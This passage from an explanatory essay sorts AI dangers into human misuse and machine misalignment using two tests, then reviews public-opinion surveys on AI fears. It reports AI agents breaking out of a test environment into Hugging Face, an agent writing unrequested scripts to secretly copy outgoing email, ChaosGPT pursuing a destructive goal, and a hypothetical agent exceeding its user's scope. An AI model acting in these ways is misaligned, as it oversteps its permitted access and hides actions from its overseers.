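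These figures show what people write about, not what is likely to happen. Similarly, a medical encyclopedia has more entries for rare diseases than for common ones. The categories also don't settle whether a harm should be attributed to AI or to the people behind it. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* attributes a risk to AI if it is due to "a decision or action made by an AI system". By that definition, the skewed job ads would probably be attributed to AI, but Johnson and Verdicchio would object that Meta designed the auction.

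### Two tests for telling the dangers apart

Amodei's list suggests a better method, because he repeatedly changes one thing about his imaginary country to see what danger remains. The same method can be applied to any machine with two questions. Would the danger remain if every user meant well (the goodwill test)? Would it remain if the machine did exactly what its operator intended (the fidelity test)?

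People "mean well" here if they don't want to harm anyone and don't go ahead knowing that they will, even if they are careless. A machine does what its operator intended if it carries out the task the operator had in mind by means the operator would accept, even if the results surprise everyone. Stricter tests would decide the matter in advance. Nearly every harm would be blamed on people if meaning well required never making mistakes, and nearly every unplanned harm would be blamed on the machine if its operator had to be pleased with every consequence.

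| Case | If every user meant well | If the machine did exactly what its operator intended | What the danger depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked vacuum images | Remains | Remains | Careless people |
| Skewed ad delivery | Remains | Remains | Incentives and the auction's rule |
| Voice-cloning fraud | Disappears | Remains | A malicious person |
| Agent that leaves its test environment | Remains | Disappears | A misaligned machine and weak isolation |
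| Agent deliberately set loose | Mostly disappears | The planned harm remains | A malicious person, and for the worst harm the machine too |
| Autonomous weapon | Remains, but smaller | Remains | Either a malicious person or a faulty machine |

Voice-cloning fraud is the clearest case of misuse. A criminal copies a young man's voice from a short recording, rings his parents and begs for bail money. The program does what the criminal wants, and making it more faithful to its user would only help the fraud. The break-in at Hugging Face by AI agents is nearly the opposite. OpenAI's staff wanted to measure an ability, and better intentions would not have kept the agents out. Better isolation might have, so negligence contributed, but isolation would have been unnecessary if the agents had stuck to the task as OpenAI meant it.

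Neither test covers the leaked pictures, because the vacuums worked as iRobot intended and the workers who posted the pictures may not have wished anyone harm. The workers and iRobot were careless with other people's privacy.

With the job ads, the result of the fidelity test depends on whose intentions count. The auction worked as Meta intended, but not as an employer who wanted applicants of both sexes intended. Much of the skew would have gone if the software had followed the employer's wishes instead of Meta's. Systems that serve several parties will often give a split result like this, so it helps to ask whose intentions each one carries out.

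#### When both causes are needed, or either is enough

When somebody deliberately sets an agent loose, human malice and the machine's own behavior can both contribute to the harm. In 2023 an anonymous user gave an early AI agent, nicknamed ChaosGPT, the goal of destroying humanity. It looked up powerful weapons and posted about them on Twitter, but it wasn't capable of going further. A more capable agent might do more harm than its user intended. Suppose an extortionist tells one to lock the files of a single hospital, and it locks the files of a hundred. His malice alone explains the loss at one hospital, but the other ninety-nine lost their files because the agent also did more than he intended.

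An autonomous weapon, meaning one that selects and attacks targets without further human direction, can kill civilians through either human misuse or its own error. A commander could use one that works exactly as directed to massacre civilians, as the commanders in *R.U.R.* use their robot soldiers. A commander trying to spare civilians could launch one that mistakes a school bus for a troop carrier. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis, so their reasons for optimism don't cover it.

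The weapon and the job ads get similar answers in the table for different reasons. Each test removes only one cause. The danger from the weapon survives because the other cause is still there, whereas the skew in the ads depends on neither. Removing both causes at once shows the difference. If Meta and its advertisers all meant well and the auction ran exactly as intended, the skew would remain until somebody noticed it and changed the rule. If commanders meant well and their weapons did what the commanders intended, most of the danger would go. The remaining danger would be structural, such as the chance that two countries with very fast weapons might each attack early for fear that the other would.

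### What each remedy can do

The most direct way to prevent misuse is to restrict access, for example by keeping voice-cloning programs away from criminals. Restricting access would have done little to help Hugging Face, because the organisation that made the agents was the one that lost control of them.

Restricting access to AI models has drawbacks even as a defense against misuse. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) that restriction gains only a few months, because rivals soon match the best models and many of them publish theirs. To gain more time, governments would have to control who may release a model, and perhaps even who may publish research. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that the American government once tried to restrict encryption software because criminals could use it, and that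 encryption later made online banking possible. They would rather make attacks harder, for example by screening orders for synthetic biology and using AI to find weak points in hospitals' computers. Critics can reply that a few months is worth having if hospitals use it to repair their systems, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that delay may help in the short run.

Restricting the strongest models to a few companies might help contain a machine that nobody could otherwise stop, but it would strengthen the companies that Jones and Chiang distrust. Publishing the models would weaken those companies, but a dangerous model could not be recalled once it was published. Someone who mainly fears the owners of AI and someone who mainly fears the machines could therefore agree that AI is dangerous and still want opposite laws.

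Better training and testing are the natural answer to misalignment, but they do less against misuse, because a request often doesn't show how the output will be used. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a request for a persuasive email, which could be for an advertising campaign or a fraud. The difference may appear only in what the user does with the email. They say that training a model to refuse harmful requests deters casual wrongdoers, but that email filters and secure browsers protect people better against determined ones.

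Work to prevent misuse by people may add to the danger of machines acting on their own. Hindustan Times reports that on 18 November 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. The agent never ran them. OpenAI isn't sure why it wrote them, but suspects the training that teaches its models to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an agent will read. If it is right, a defence against malicious people led an agent to write scripts that nobody had asked for.

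Rules on companies can address both dangers. A company that must pay for harm its agents cause has a reason to test them properly and to check who its customers are. Such rules also cover negligence and harmful intended use, which better training and restricted access do little about.

Narayanan and Kapoor cite self-driving cars as evidence that rules can work. Waymo was the most careful of the leading companies and became the most successful. Cruise took more risks, lost its licence and closed, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. They contrast this with social media, where companies have competed to make their feeds more compelling and regulators have been slow to act. It is easy to identify the car that hit someone but much harder to show that a feed has harmed anyone, and researchers still disagree about whether feeds do. A rule that relies on complaints from victims would do little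 about skewed job ads, because the victims never see them.

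## What people say they fear when asked

The goodwill and fidelity tests sort dangers but don't show which ones people fear. Pollsters have asked about that for more than a decade. When people rate a list of worries about AI, they tend to put misuse by other people near the top. They object most clearly to machines acting alone when asked about a particular decision, such as who gets parole or whom a weapon kills.

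### Robots, jobs and snooping

In 2017, Liang and Lee reported that about 26% of a national sample of 1,541 Americans had a heightened fear of autonomous robots and AI. People with lower incomes and less education reported more of this fear, as Dong, Conway and colleagues note in *Fears About Artificial Intelligence Across 20 Countries and Six Domains of Application*. The figure covers robots and AI together, so it doesn't show what people feared about them.

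Chapman University's yearly Survey of American Fears asks people to rate a list of things from 1 (not afraid) to 4 (very afraid). The sociologist Paul McClure analysed a sample of 1,541 people from the survey and classed more than a third as "technophobes", who fear robots, AI and technology they don't understand. According to Baylor University's *People Afraid of Robots Are Much More Likely to Fear Losing Their Jobs* (2017), these people were also much more likely to fear losing their jobs to technology and to have anxiety-related problems. Some of the fear of robots may therefore be fear of employers who use them to replace workers. McClure's share is larger than Liang and Lee's, perhaps partly because he included unfamiliar technology in general. There is no natural cutoff for counting someone as fearful, so all such shares depend on the one researchers choose.

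In the 2015 edition, about 1,500 adults rated 88 fears. Nextgov's *Americans Are More Afraid of Robots Than Death* (2015) reports that three of the top five involved technology: cyberterrorism, corporate tracking of personal information, and government tracking of personal information. All three are things that people do to other people, and robots were not in the top five despite the article's title.

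The results were similar ten years later, in 2025. Chapman University's *The Chapman Survey of American Fears, Wave 11* (2025) found that 50.7% of Americans were afraid or very afraid of companies tracking their personal data, and 49.2% of AI replacing people at work. The figure for AI at work was 46.8% a year earlier, in *The Chapman Survey of American Fears, Wave 10* (2024). Far more people in 2025, 69.1%, were afraid of corrupt government officials.

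A British survey for the Royal Society found people more scared of AI in household devices and self-driving cars than of AI that predicts crime or diagnoses disease, according to Nextgov's *People Are Scared of Artificial Intelligence For All the Wrong Reasons* (2017). This seems to conflict with people's calm about robot vacuums, but someone who hears "AI in the home" may picture something much more powerful than a vacuum. A car or a household robot can also visibly hurt its owner, whereas police software works out of sight, like the auction that skewed job ads.

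Cave, Coughlan and Dihal surveyed 1,078 people in the UK for *Scary Robots* (2019). Those who had heard of AI rated eight statements about more specific possibilities, from 1 (concerned) to 10 (excited), and rated how likely each was to come true. The table includes only the three lowest and three highest scores on each scale.

| What AI might do | Concerned | Excited | Think it likely |
|---|---|---|---|
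| Make daily life easier by doing more tasks | 13% | 29% | 48% |
| Strengthen "our military power" with smarter weapons | 34% | 17% | 42% |
| Enable computers to become "more powerful than us" | 45% | 7% | 30% |
| Make people over-reliant and replace humans in jobs, relationships and socialising | 51% | 8% | 35% |
| Make people prefer AI to human company | 51% | 8% | 18% |

More Britons were concerned about powerful computers than about smarter weapons, but given the wording, this doesn't show that they feared machines more than what people do with them. The weapons belong to "our" military, so many people will have read the statement as good news, and an enemy's smarter weapons would surely have concerned more of them. A computer "more powerful than us" might be acting for itself or for its owner.

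Before showing people the statements, the researchers asked them to describe AI to a friend. A quarter mentioned robots, and 36 people wrote little more than "scary" or "creepy", which sounds more like eeriness than a judgement of risk. Later, about 62% said they had no influence over how AI develops, and many of them blamed companies, scientists or politicians. One, who wrote that governments were "too weak to reel in the maniacs creating Artificial Intelligence", evidently feared the people making AI, and perhaps AI itself.

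### Sixteen worries, or one

In *Study Report*, an October 2025 survey for the website Clearer Thinking, Travis M. asked 403 people in the United States how concerned they were about 16 possible problems with AI, from 0 (not at all) to 4 (extremely). The top three were misinformation, scams and manipulation, and authoritarian control, all of them mainly things that people do with AI. Weapons that kill without human oversight came sixth, and giving up more and more control to AI came seventh. Superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people in every field and gains the power to shape civilisation, came thirteenth.

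Even among the low-ranked problems, all but the possible suffering of AI itself averaged above 2, or "somewhat concerned". The top three scored clearly higher than the bottom twelve, but the order in the middle is uncertain because many scores were too close to separate. The definitions people read may also have affected their answers. Superintelligence was described as a "hypothetical scenario", while the definition of scams included faking the voice of someone they know.

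People who worried a lot about one problem tended to worry about the others. The average correlation between answers to two questions was 0.48, and a single factor accounted for about half of the variation in answers to all 16. These are nearly the same finding, though Travis M. presents them as two pieces of evidence that people have an overall level of concern about AI. If every pair of answers had a correlation of exactly 0.48, the strongest factor would account for (1 + 15 × 0.48) ÷ 16, or 51%, of the variation.

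The correlation is harder to interpret. People may have a single attitude to AI that affects their answers about both scams and superintelligence. Or some people may worry about everything, and would also have given high scores to influenza and burglary. Or people may answer out of habit, for example by always choosing a number near the top of the scale. Pollsters could distinguish these explanations by asking about worries unrelated to AI, and by rewording some questions so that a high number means less worry.

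General worry is probably part of this fear. McClure said that technophobes "are not simply a subgroup of generally fearful people", but he also found that they suffered more from anxiety.

The clearest hint that some people tend to agree with whatever statements they are shown comes from *The social anatomy of AI anxiety* (Uğur and Dursun, 2025). The researchers, at Sakarya University in Türkiye, asked 1,151 adults how far they agreed with 63 statements. General anxiety about AI correlated with eagerness to learn about it (0.61), and suspicion about surveillance and misuse correlated with confidence in using technology (0.46). A habit of agreeing may explain this, or anxious people might want to learn about AI because they take it seriously. But once the researchers accounted for the other scales, eagerness to learn went with *less* anxiety, so it would be unwise to read much into either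 result.

Stein (2024) objects more generally to questionnaires that split attitudes to AI into several parts. One well-known questionnaire scores "acceptance" and "fear" separately, although these are arguably two ends of the same spectrum.

Still, neither general worry nor an answering habit fully explains the Clearer Thinking results. More conservative participants were less concerned about inequality (a correlation of -0.22) and discrimination (-0.16), but politics made no clear difference to the other 14 worries. People who described themselves as spiritual were more worried about killer drones (0.25) and superintelligence (0.20). Someone who gives high ratings out of habit would rate inequality highly too. Most likely, people have a general attitude to AI and some particular fears as well.

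Someone who worries about misuse of AI will usually worry about the machines themselves as well. The two worries can still be distinct, just as the heights of fathers and sons are different quantities even though their correlation is about 0.5.

Uğur and Dursun measured fear of a machine revolt on its own scale, with statements such as "AI may one day act against human control." Answers averaged 3.03 out of 5, almost exactly neutral, but they varied more than on any other scale, so people disagreed a good deal. Answers averaged 3.39 for statements such as "AI is being secretly used to monitor society" and 3.41 for a third group that included "People often overlook the societal consequences of AI." The researchers call this third scale "sociotechnical blindness", Johnson and Verdicchio's term for forgetting the people behind a machine, but a participant who scores high on it thinks *others*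 are overlooking something, which is nearly the opposite.

These averages suggest that people find surveillance more believable than revolt. They don't show that people fear surveillance more, since a calm person could agree that others overlook AI's consequences. The researchers also left fear of revolt out of their analysis of what predicts general anxiety about AI, so its influence can't be compared with the other fears' influence. Their participants came from mailing lists, social media, schools and public institutions, and were not a random sample of any country.

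### AI acting alone, or in the wrong hands

National polls have larger and better samples, but many don't list machines that act for themselves among the possible worries. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Americans said what impact they expected AI to have in 13 areas over the next ten years. In June and July, 69% expected a negative impact on personal privacy and data security, 61% on children's safety online, 58% on jobs and 51% on the accuracy of news and information online. None of the 13 areas concerned AI acting by itself. People who mainly feared that could say so only indirectly, perhaps when pollsters asked about AI's impact on the country as a whole, which 39% expected to be negative and 18% positive.

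Other polls measure how concerned people are but not what concerns them. In Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), 52% of Americans said in June that the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in March that 80% were very or somewhat concerned. The figures are compatible because Pew let people say they were equally concerned and excited, which 37% did, while Quinnipiac asked about concern and excitement separately.

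In 2025 the polling company Civiqs asked Americans, "In what ways do you think Artificial Intelligence is unsafe?" and let them answer in their own words rather than choose from a list. Its staff used AI to help sort 4,565 answers by the concern each person expressed most strongly. According to Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025), 14% were mainly concerned about malicious use and another 8% about deepfakes, impersonation and identity fraud. Another 8% were mainly concerned about AI becoming autonomous, and many of them cited the *Terminator* films. Misuse was therefore nearly three times as common an answer as autonomy. One person thought the technology harmless and wrote that "it is humans with bad intentions that are the problem."

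However, the largest group, at 21%, was mainly worried about mistakes and false information, such as a chatbot inventing its sources. This can happen without anyone intending harm or a machine having a goal of its own. A further 12% complained of a lack of control and regulation. The answers Civiqs quotes from this group are mostly about companies and regulators rather than about losing control of AI. One respondent asked who is monitoring the experts who write the code.

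Counting only each person's strongest concern also hides the fact that some people have more than one. Someone who wrote two lines about fraud and one about a robot uprising would count only towards fraud. People also answered almost a year before OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, when it was easier to dismiss an AI acting on its own as something out of films.

A pollster could ask, "Which worries you more, that AI will do harm nobody asked it to do, or that people will deliberately use AI to do harm?" The question would need options for "both equally" and "neither", and half the sample should hear the two dangers in the opposite order. People who mainly worry about their jobs would still have trouble answering, because an employer who replaces them with an AI usually means them no harm and the AI is doing what the employer wants.

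### Decisions people want humans to make

People object much more strongly to machines acting alone when asked about particular decisions. In a survey of 5,154 American adults in July 2026, fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision without human supervision on hiring, loans, college admission, parole or priority for a medical procedure. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports that many more would accept it as an assistant, 34% for hiring and 26% for parole. Supervision therefore makes a large difference, but 45% to 54% didn't want AI involved in these decisions at all, so they must object to more than its independence.

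People also want a human involved even when they have no reason to doubt the machine's ability. A Quinnipiac University poll asked Americans to suppose that AI had proved more accurate than a human at reading medical scans. 81% wanted both, 14% would rely on a human alone, and 3% would rely on the AI alone. Wanting both is reasonable if the human might catch some of the AI's mistakes, but the 14% are harder to explain by accuracy. In the same poll, 80% were unwilling to have a job in which an AI program assigned their tasks and schedules.

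People may have these fears even if they expect the machine to obey. They might object to an AI that decides on parole, for example, because they couldn't plead with it or hold it to account, even if it did exactly what the government wanted by methods the government approved of.

Dong and colleagues tried to explain why people object to AI in some jobs more than others. They surveyed 10,000 people in 20 countries, 500 in each, about AI working as doctors, judges, managers, care workers, religious workers and journalists. Participants rated their fear of each from 0 to 100. They feared AI judges most or second most in every country, and AI journalists least or second least in 17 of the 20. Average fear across the six jobs was above 64 in India, Saudi Arabia and the United States, and below 53 in Turkey, Japan and China.

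The researchers thought people would be afraid when they expected AI to lack the qualities a job requires. Participants rated how much a job, such as being a judge, requires warmth, sincerity, tolerance, fairness, competence, determination, intelligence and imagination, and then how much of each quality AI could ever have. The researchers counted how many of the eight qualities participants thought AI could have to the required degree.

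Each quality that AI could match went with about one point less fear on a 100-point scale, which is a tiny effect. The number of matched qualities explained only 0.4% of the variation between individual answers, but about 40% of the variation between national averages for each job. It is therefore useful for predicting which jobs will cause the most alarm in a country, but helps little in explaining why one person there is more afraid than another. People also feared AI judges more than it predicted. Dong and colleagues don't know why, though a judge's power to take away someone's freedom is an obvious candidate.

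For *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States, in January 2026. They asked how appropriate people found six military uses of AI, on a scale from 1 to 7. Three didn't involve killing: finding enemy supply routes in satellite images, recommending safe evacuation routes, and controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications. The other three were identifying targets for air strikes, suggesting ways to attack during combat, and operating a defence system that destroys enemy units "without human intervention".

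The last of these had the least support in every country, but its average fell below the middle of the scale only in the United Kingdom, at 3.89. Support for the three non-lethal uses was fairly similar, although the drones acted with much more independence than the software that reads satellite images. This suggests that people don't much mind a machine operating unattended, even in a war, but mind it a good deal more when the machine kills.

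The system that acted without human intervention was also the only one of the six that killed anyone directly. The other two lethal uses only informed or advised people. The comparison therefore can't isolate how much the lack of human intervention matters. To do that, the researchers would need a seventh case in which the same system fires only after a soldier approves each shot.

Small changes in wording matter here too. Americans in this study on average found it appropriate for the military to use AI to "identify potential targets for future air strikes". Two months later, 51% of respondents to a Quinnipiac University poll opposed the military using AI to select targets, and 36% supported it. The surveys differed in other ways, but only the first wording leaves the decision with a human.

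People who thought AI was risky were slightly more supportive of its military uses overall. Jungherr and colleagues had predicted the opposite. They suggest that people who see AI as dangerous may also think their country needs it when its enemies have it. If that is right, people who worry a lot about AI don't necessarily want less of it.

### What the percentages measure

Worry about jobs appears in nearly all these surveys, so it shows how much depends on the question.

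| Survey | What it measured | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Civiqs, 2025 | Jobs and economic effects are the main way AI is unsafe | 9% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, March 2026 | Employed people concerned that AI may make their own job obsolete | 30% |
| Chapman University, 2025 | Afraid or very afraid of AI replacing people at work | 49% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 | AI will have a negative impact on jobs within ten years | 58% |
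| Pew Research Center, June 2026 | AI will lead to fewer jobs within twenty years | 71% |

All five figures are for Americans, and they can all be correct. Many people think jobs will disappear without expecting to lose their own, and few of them would call job loss a safety issue. But someone could pick one of these figures to argue that Americans are mainly afraid of being replaced, or another to argue that they hardly think about it.

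A ranking also depends on which worries the researchers list. Children's safety online was the second most common of the six worries that Annenberg asked about in the summer of 2026, but it wasn't among Clearer Thinking's 16, so it couldn't outrank misinformation there. Splitting a worry into several items changes the order too. If Clearer Thinking had listed "AI that breaks into other companies' computers by itself" beside "superintelligence", fear of machines acting alone might have ranked higher.

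We can infer little about how bad people think an outcome would be from how many of them worry about it. Suppose a woman believes there is a 50% chance that a scammer will cheat her out of $500 and a 1% chance that an AI will escape human control and cause a catastrophe. She could reasonably rank scams first because they are more likely, or the catastrophe first because it would be so much worse. A pollster who asks only how "concerned" she is can't tell which reason she used. Cave and colleagues avoided part of this problem by asking about likelihood separately, and found that people thought smarter weapons were more likely than powerful computers but less worrying.

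Even a perfectly accurate survey of people's concern about AI wouldn't measure how dangerous AI is. Pew Research Center found that 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in both 2023 and 2026, although the share among adults under 30 rose from 42% to 55%. In those three years AI became far more capable and AI agents broke into real companies, so the overall level of concern can't have followed the danger closely.

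Many of the people answering also know little about how AI works. When the Rutgers researchers asked participants whether each of 12 statements about AI was accurate, the average score was 48%. Daily users averaged 49%, although 82% of them said they understood the basics. People can prefer that a human decide on their parole without understanding AI, but they would need to understand it to judge how likely an AI agent is to do something nobody asked for. Poll answers on that question mostly reflect what people have heard.
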